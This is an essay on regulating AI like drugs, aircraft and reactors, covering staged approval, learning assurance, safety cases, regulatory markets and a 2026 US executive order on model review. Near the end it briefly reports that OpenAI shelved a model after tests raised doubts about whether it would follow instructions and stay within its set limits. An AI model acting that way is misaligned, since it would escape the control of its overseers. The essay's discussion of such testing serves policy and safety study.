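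Europe has approved at least one narrower product. In 2025 Prof. Valmed became the first language-model tool to get the European safety mark as a moderate-risk medical device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. It uses a version of ChatGPT's underlying model but searches for answers in a curated database of guidelines and published research. Clinicians use it and can check its answers against those documents.

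The FDA and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) both accept that their rules need to change. In November 2025 the FDA's outside advisers discussed how to evaluate a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression. At an industry conference in October 2026, officials from both agencies described their work on better-suited frameworks, as reported in RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Neither agency has yet adopted a separate approval procedure for generative AI.

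Existing rules also poorly fit models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the government should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Lighter rules make sense because a hospital can watch its own model closely and switch it off in a day. But a company selling models nationwide could also claim to qualify for the lighter rules, as happened with drugs mixed by pharmacists.

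### Britain's learner plates

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up as an independent adviser, published its recommendations in September 2026. Its diagnosis is close to the third condition for central regulation. It says existing rules "were largely designed for products that are more static", while AI products may change rapidly and perform differently from one hospital to another (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). It also found that the makers of many AI products put them in the lowest risk class themselves, so regulators know little about the products' risks.

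The commission's main proposal for new models is staged authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers must display in Britain. A new model would first go, with extra safeguards, to selected hospitals that had shown they could supervise it. The company would collect evidence there and could later apply for full authorisation. Monitoring would continue while the product was in use, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

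The proposal replaces some testing before release with evidence gathered afterwards from a limited number of patients. This suits hospital software better than a pill sold in every pharmacy, because the software is easier to withdraw. But if the company updated the model four times while 20,000 patients went through the first stage, each of the five versions would have data on only about 4,000 patients, unless the MHRA had grounds to pool the results.

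Staged authorisation also depends on supervision, but doctors who have seen a model get 500 cases right may stop checking it carefully. The commission wants hospitals to assess whether they are ready and contracts to state who is responsible for each safeguard.

These are still only recommendations, and the government has yet to publish its response. In the meantime, the MHRA is testing parts of the approach in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through new problems together. Templeman-Coleman (2026), *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, describes a project in which a health service team explored how to plan updates in advance for a tool based on a language model. The programme's third phase began in October, with funding for longer tests, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

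### Aircraft that have finished learning

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are starting with models that finish learning before certification. If each aircraft kept learning from its own flights, the type certificate for a fleet of 1,000 would soon cover 1,000 slightly different designs, and the record of one aircraft would be weaker evidence about the others.

In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. Engineers can examine learned AI before it flies, but they would have to keep checking learning AI throughout its service. The agency wants to begin with low-risk uses and build up experience. EASA's 2024 guidance likewise covers only models trained beforehand, and only systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA made its first formal regulatory proposal on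 AI in November 2025.

The usual software checks don't work on a neural network, even when the model is frozen. For critical flight software, engineers trace every piece of code to a written requirement and run tests until they have exercised all of it. A neural network's code is a short set of arithmetic operations that runs in full for almost any input, so a single photograph can exercise all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

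EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, replaces evidence about the code with evidence about the data and the training. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For example, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean have studied a camera that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. Its domain might specify daylight, a range of distances and approach angles, a minimum visibility and certain kinds of runway.

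The applicant must then show that the training data cover this domain, that the labels are accurate, that engineers can trace where each image came from, and that the test images are independent of the training images. The applicant must also measure the model's performance on the test images and check whether small changes to an image cause errors. In flight, the system should detect when it is outside this domain so that the pilot can take over.

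The amount of data needed depends heavily on how narrow the domain is. Five conditions that can each take four values give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so 100 images of each would come to about 100,000. Eight such conditions give 65,536 combinations, and the applicant would need about 6.5 million images. The images also have to come from many different flights, since 1,000 frames from one landing provide little more information than a few.

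Even a very large set of images can't show that a model fails less than once in a billion hours, so the agencies are starting with uses where a pilot or another system can catch the mistake. Very small networks are a partial exception. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with only five inputs and 300 neurons, and proved that they would never give certain kinds of bad advice for any input in a specified range. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of weights and free text as its input.

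### Reactors

Nuclear operators have mostly used AI for work that doesn't control the plant, such as sorting maintenance reports. In late 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing a generative AI tool that searches its technical documents. An American operator can make many changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if they meet criteria such as not raising the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. A document search tool can meet those criteria, but an operator that wanted a neural network to run a reactor's safety systems would need the NRC's approval.

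The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024. They kept their existing safety requirements and advised designers to limit the consequences if an AI component fails, partly because engineers have no established way to calculate how often it will fail. Without a failure rate, analysts can't include the component in a probabilistic risk assessment as they would a pump.

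### From bounded tools to general-purpose models

Regulators in all three fields fit AI into their procedures by freezing the version and narrowing the use, which works reasonably well. Feeding-tube software, for example, is used to answer one question, and a radiologist can check the answer. Its maker can test it on a representative sample of the X-rays it will be used on, changes to it stay within a plan, and the maker can contact the hospitals that buy it. The software meets the conditions for central regulation about as well as many ordinary devices do, even though nobody can explain what its weights mean. Many cleared devices have thin clinical evidence mainly because the standard is lenient, and the FDA or Congress could raise it.

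A regulator can freeze a general-purpose model just as easily, since it can identify the exact file. Narrowing the model's use is much harder. People buy such a model because it will help with almost anything, so its developer can't list the operating conditions as an aircraft manufacturer can. A plan for future changes would also have to cover abilities that nobody expects. The FDA requires a new application when a developer extends X-ray software to recognise a second condition, but a new general-purpose model may improve at thousands of tasks at once, and its developer may learn about some of those improvements from customers.

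A regulator could still approve particular uses one at a time, as Europe did with Prof. Valmed. That would protect patients whose doctors use the approved tool, but not people who put the same questions to the underlying model directly, and it wouldn't stop criminals from using the model for something else. The tool's maker would also depend on the model's developer, which could change or retire the model or be forced to switch it off. A hospital product built on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped working on the evening of June 12, 2026, even if a medical regulator had carefully approved it.

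## Whether the conditions are necessary and whether law can create them

Frontier AI fits the five conditions for central regulation less well than drugs or airliners do. Sceptics often draw a strong conclusion from this:

1. Central regulation has worked only where the product had clear boundaries, tests predicted its behaviour, designs changed slowly, the regulator could see and judge the industry, and the authorities could withdraw a dangerous product.
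2. Frontier AI lacks these conditions.
3. Therefore, central regulation of frontier AI will fail.

The conclusion also requires that central regulation *can* work only where the conditions hold. Past successes don't establish this. Drugs, airliners and reactors are only three cases, and if several conditions were present in all three, the cases don't show which ones mattered. Cases in which a government tried approval regulation without the conditions would be more informative, but they are rare.

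Taken strictly, the first premise is also false. Drug regulation works with little design stability, since each new molecule is tested in its own trials, and the NRC has licensed reactors without a long record for any one design. The second premise is too broad. A regulator can identify a model file exactly and have a hosted model switched off within hours, but it has no test for rare catastrophic behaviour.

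Carpenter and Ezell found many ways in which drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly, but they warn against treating their list as an "impossibility result". New policies or changes in the industry might still create the missing conditions.

### What approval cannot do without

An approval system is pointless if its decisions don't affect what people use, or if test results don't affect its decisions. Four conditions must hold to avoid this. The regulator must be able to tell whether the product on sale is the one it approved. It must learn of a product before many people use it. Dangerous products must, on average, do worse on its tests than safe ones. And when it refuses a product, most people who would have used it must go without it.

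The other conditions make approval less work or more accurate. If designs change quickly, the agency has to test each version more thoroughly. If its staff know less than the firm's engineers, they will make more mistakes. If it can't withdraw a product it has approved, it should demand more evidence beforehand. An agency with all these problems would be slow and often wrong, but it could still keep some dangerous products off the market.

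How good the tests have to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose a share p of new models is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does harm H, and refusing a safe one forgoes a benefit B. A test catches a share c of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for a share a of the safe ones. Refusing every model that fails the test is better than approving everything if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × a × B.

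Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, each dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, and each safe model is worth $10 billion. A test that catches only 60% of the dangerous models prevents an average of $1.2 billion of harm per model reviewed. If it wrongly fails 5% of safe models, it forgoes an average of $0.49 billion in benefits, so it is well worth using. If it wrongly fails 20%, it forgoes $1.96 billion, and the regulator would do better to ignore it. If the test fails safe models at the same rate as dangerous ones, the result carries no information, and the regulator might as well approve everything or refuse everything.

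A weak test can therefore justify an approval system if the test is quick. If the review delayed every model at a cost of $1 billion each, the cost of delay would outweigh the $0.71 billion gain from the better of these two tests.

This supports a narrower version of the sceptical argument. Approval would have almost no effect on models that foreign developers publish for anyone to download, because a refusal wouldn't stop people from using them. It would also do little about dangers that no current test can detect. Approval could make a difference for a hosted model from a known company, and for dangers that tests can detect at least some of the time.

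### Knowledge that companies would not have paid for

The conditions that make drug regulation work were mostly missing when the 1906 law took effect. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the Department of Agriculture's Division of Chemistry was responsible for enforcing the law's labelling rules. Officials had no list of the drugs on the market and no accepted way to tell whether a drug worked. Vaccines were an exception, since Congress had created something like an approval system for them in 1902.

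Under the 1938 law, the FDA received a file on each new drug before it went on sale. The 1962 law required proof that drugs worked, including those that had entered the market since 1938, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help review these older drugs. The agency eventually found that about 1,050 of the more than 3,400 products were ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

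Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, explains why nobody had found this out sooner. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, argues that the FDA's core function is "to generate and validate information about medicines", not, as is usually thought, to protect people from bad ones. Anyone can use the results of a clinical trial once they are known, so companies have too little reason to pay for one. Patents solve only half of this problem, because a company with a patent profits from favorable results about a drug that nobody else may sell, but hardly anyone profits enough from unfavorable results to pay for finding them.

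For example, suppose a trial that exposed a useless drug would cost $50 million and move $200 million in profits to the drug's five rivals in equal shares. Each rival would gain $40 million, so none would run the trial, although together they would gain four times its cost. Approval regulation makes the drug's own manufacturer pay for the trial.

The agency then has to check the results. Kapczynski reports that a typical review covers hundreds of thousands of pages, sometimes including individual patients' records. She contrasts this with rating hotels, which private firms do well. She thinks private firms could check drugs properly only if they had so much access and money that they would become small regulators themselves.

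Even when the law requires tests, they reveal only what somebody chose to look for. Early in the development of Vioxx, Merck's scientists worried about its effects on the heart, but none of the studies that Merck ran to win approval was designed to measure those effects.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, applies Kapczynski's point to AI. It takes the FDA as a lesson in "optimizing regulatory design for information production, rather than just product safety". The drug industry was once about as opaque as the AI industry is now, and it became less so because companies had to investigate and document their products before selling them. The institute adds that AI policy concentrates on harm and rarely requires developers to show that their systems work as claimed, although without evidence of benefits nobody can judge whether a given risk is worth taking.

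The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency. It thinks FDA-style review works best for particular applications, and that testing a general-purpose model for all its possible harms may be intractable. For general-purpose models, it suggests mandatory documentation and methods from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

### Where the science came from

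Pharmacology and statistics were advancing independently of regulation, which is a good argument against the claim that regulation created its own conditions. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the case for random assignment in the 1920s at an agricultural research station in England. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, for tuberculosis. In 1954 an American charity organised a trial of the polio vaccine involving more than a million children. Drug approval laws prompted none of this work. When Congress demanded "adequate and well-controlled investigations" in 1962, experts already knew how to carry them out.

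Carpenter and Ezell accept much of this. They say that drug regulation depended heavily on simultaneous developments in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials, and that research at the National Cancer Institute shaped the FDA's idea of testing in phases. But Kapczynski credits FDA officials with inventing the phases. Both accounts can be largely right, since an agency can adapt a method from researchers and make a whole industry use it.

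The history suggests that law can create some conditions much more easily than others. It can make an industry visible within a year or two by requiring firms to register and report. It can define which products are covered and give officials the power to stop sales. It can even slow design changes. Certifying a new aircraft design takes so long that a manufacturer has a reason to modify an old one instead, but a rule that slows changes also slows improvements in safety.

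Law can't produce a test that predicts behaviour if nobody knows how to build one. It can fund research, and it can require firms to run the best tests available, which is roughly what the 1938 law did for drug safety. Congress didn't require evidence that drugs worked until 1962, and by then the methods for producing it were ready. An AI approval law passed today would be more like the 1938 law than the 1962 one, at least for the most serious dangers.

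### Whether to wait

Congress tightened the drug laws step by step, mostly after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell recommend a similarly gradual approach for AI, starting with lighter rules and using the experience to design stricter ones. They also raise the main objection to this approach, which is that the worst risks from AI, if they materialise, may leave a situation that is hard to escape, and so may call for strict rules from the start. A government that waits for better tests lets developers release their models in the meantime.

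This argument has merit, but it supports strictness more than it supports approval regulation. Suppose that a dangerous model in the earlier example would do $1,000 billion of harm. Approving every model would then cost an average of $20 billion per model, and refusing every model would cost $9.8 billion. Refusing only the models that fail the weak test would cost about $8.5 billion, which is only slightly better than a ban, because the test misses 40% of the dangerous models. If the test caught 95% of them with the same false alarms, the cost would fall to about $1.5 billion. A government should therefore be willing to spend more on better tests when the stakes are higher.

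The 2% in this example is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive rule. They say regulators should also consider how people would respond as a disaster developed.

The case for waiting is that early rules can be wrong and hard to remove. Officials who don't yet know what to measure will choose something easy to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. AI Now complained in 2024 that the threshold in the 2023 executive order was so high that it excluded every system then in operation. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may then defend it because it keeps competitors out.

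Opponents of AI licensing think it would entrench the largest firms in this way. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The objection is strong against a rule that covers all AI but weaker against one that covers only frontier models, whose developers already spend far more than $20 million on training. But a new firm trying to reach the frontier would still face an agency that knew the existing frontier developers better.

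Europe's experience with drugs suggests that strict countries don't always lose out. European regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards American standards rather than the reverse. Many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter than America's.

The case for acting early is strongest for published weights, because nobody can recall them, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if slowly.

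### Designs that need fewer conditions

A government that can't meet all the conditions for product approval can choose a form of regulation that needs fewer of them.

| Design | What it can do without | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Predictive tests and stable designs | A way to identify models and stop the use of unregistered ones |
| Regulating the firm | A rule for when a changed model is a new one | Access to the firm and the skill to judge how it is run |
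| Management-based rules | Standard tests and stable designs | Inspectors who can tell a good plan from a bad one |
| Safety cases | A fixed list of tests | A clearly defined system, and reviewers who can find the flaw in a new argument |
| Licensed private regulators | Detailed technical knowledge inside government | A way to measure results, so that government can judge the private regulators |
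| Liability | Any review before release | A visible harm, a provable cause and a defendant who can pay |
| Staged approval | Complete evidence at the early stages | Nearly all the conditions by the final stage |

Registration is the least demanding option for a regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposed it for large models in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Hadfield explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that a developer would tell the government the model's size, the data and computation that went into it, the tests run on it, and what the company knows about the risks. The government would keep this information confidential, and the model wouldn't have to meet any standard.

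Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers have to check that a new employee may legally work. The government could then suspend a dangerous model's registration, and law-abiding businesses would stop using it, even if the developer was abroad. Registration would give the government much of the visibility it lacks and some of the power to withdraw a model. But a criminal who runs a downloaded copy won't check the register, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check it when it runs an open-weight model internally.

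Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulatory duties should fall on the companies that do the most AI development, not on models above some size.

Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), apply management-based regulation to AI. They think AI is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to know where to put fixed barriers, or guardrails. Under a leash, a firm could develop its models as it liked, provided that it managed the risks and kept watching for new ones. This approach doesn't work unless someone oversees the firm. Hadfield objects that rules of this kind let private companies decide how much risk is acceptable. She thinks that is tolerable in food safety, where people understand the risks well, but not for a new technology that could affect almost every part of the economy.

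A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil platform after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several arguments that an AI developer could make. It could argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent the model from causing one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. The argument can change with the technology, so the regulator doesn't need a standard test.

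A long, well-organised safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. Reviewers of AI safety cases would need to know enough to notice such a mistake.

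### Private regulators with public licences

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more unusual design, which they call a regulatory market. The government sets the result it wants, for example that a model not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It licenses several private regulators, which work out the technical requirements and test companies' models. Each AI company must choose one of these regulators and follow its rules. The government checks the regulators' results and can suspend their licences.

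Hadfield argues that governments are too slow and know too little to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards give the public no say in how much risk is acceptable. She proposes that the government set the goal and private regulators compete to find better ways of testing. These regulators could raise money from investors and hire experts a government couldn't afford. Her nearest existing example is FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, though FINRA has no competitors.

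The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities paid agencies to rate the securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield answers that a private regulator that fails to meet the government's goal loses its licence and therefore all its customers. Its competitors also have a reason to report it.

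That works only if the government can detect the failure, which is hard when the failure is rare. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the chance of a disaster among its clients to 1% a year, and a lax one lets it rise to 2%. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lax one 82%. The government would therefore have to examine the private regulators' methods instead of waiting for results, which would take much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without. So regulatory markets look more promising for frequent, measurable harms, such as biased hiring software, than for catastrophes.

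Liability needs no decision before release, but because a catastrophe would bankrupt the firm, it can only supplement the other designs.

### Approval in stages

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes keeping approval regulation but applying it at several stages of a model's development, and only to the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would continue to monitor the model afterwards.

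There is no model to test at the first of these gates. The regulator can judge only the developer's plans, its security and its record with earlier models, so this gate is a form of management-based regulation. It still gives the regulator early notice of new models, and it covers the period when a developer might use a new model internally. The deployment gate requires nearly everything that ordinary product approval does. Salvador accepts that it would be hard to run reliable experiments on a model, to specify when a model is ready for release, and to prevent unapproved deployment.

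Two gates also create the financial problem that led the NRC to offer combined licences for reactors. A developer could spend $1 billion on an approved training run and then fail to get permission to deploy the model. The NRC responded by settling the standards before construction began, but nobody yet knows how to settle standards for a model's abilities before it is trained.

A regulator could also add stages after training in which selected customers use the model first, as in the learner-plate scheme proposed for British hospitals. This works well for common faults, because a few thousand users will soon find them. It protects less against a model that could help one malicious user do enormous harm, unless the early customers are carefully chosen and the regulator looks at more than their complaints.

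### Hassett's remark and the June order

In 2026, officials in the American government argued over whether AI should have its own FDA. In April, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering an executive order on such models. According to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Hassett wanted future models that might create vulnerabilities to go through a process and be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

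The government already had some practice testing models. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that a federal agency had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But companies took part voluntarily, and the agency had no veto.

The White House soon distanced itself from Hassett's comparison. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, said that the president would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, and that David Sacks, who had advised the president on AI, still worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory. On May 21 the White House called off a planned signing. Lawfare quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation", and describes fears that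 the review would turn into licensing and help China take the lead.

On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the review period had shrunk from 90 days in the draft to 30. The order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance permission, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Sacks cited that disclaimer on the day of the signing as proof that the order would not create an FDA for AI.

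The order nevertheless created much of what an approval system would need. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a review period managed by the government. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the White House chief of staff helps decide which models the order covers. No comparable political official helps decide which drugs the FDA reviews.

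Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government also got OpenAI to pause the launch of GPT-5.6. Yet on July 3 Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he explained that a central agency would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" and slow the industry down.

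### The arguments about pre-approval

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, sets out the critics' case. Its main example is the late arrival of beta-blockers in the United States. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, while an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months. Delaying a drug harms patients with the diseases it treats, but delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and the rest of the economy at once. The essay also argues that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech looks like unconstitutional censorship. It accepts voluntary tests, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer networks.

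Other critics object to the comparison itself. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that the FDA is a poor model because AI models are not drugs. Stoica (2026), a computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that regulation should depend on what a system does in practice, not on what it might be capable of. That is sound advice for most software, but it is less helpful for a system that can write cyberweapons, since the first clear evidence of what it does in practice might be an attack.

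The FDA doesn't require drugs to be "proven safe," which the critics are right to call an impossible standard. It approves cancer drugs that it knows will seriously harm some patients, because the expected benefit is greater. An approval system for AI could weigh benefits in the same way, though it would have to estimate the benefits of a product with thousands of uses. The figure of 10 to 15 years for drug development is also a little misleading, because most of that time goes to research and trials, and the FDA's own review takes only about one year.

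Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, took the other side in October on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton said that a company can't invent a drug and start selling it without first convincing the FDA, which costs around a billion dollars. He thought AI companies should face a requirement at least as demanding. He also said that people were already using AI to improve AI, and guessed that the situation might become much worse in only a year or two.

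The report adds that OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within the limits set for it. Supporters of approval can say that the tests were good enough to justify stopping a release, while opponents can say that the company stopped without a law. Both points are fair, but a company under more commercial pressure might have read the same results differently.

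### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration says that on August 1 it finished its framework for reviewing models, but it hasn't published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the document, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis, and on September 1 it sued four government offices to get them. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's side. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but says the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress. The administration says the framework is voluntary.

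In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It remains unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding the details.

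The government can't refuse a release under the June order, so the system is not formally approval regulation. But a company that skips the review has to consider that the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models in one evening under a different law. If companies submit their models mainly because of that risk, the government has a veto in practice, though nobody has had to define its limits.

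Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for cyberweapons could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the FDA protects companies' trade secrets and still publishes what evidence it expects and, generally, its reviews of the drugs it approves. Other companies and researchers can learn from those documents, and a company that disagrees with a decision can appeal. If the AI framework stays secret, officials may learn a lot about testing models, but outside scientists won't be able to correct the officials' mistakes or build on their findings.
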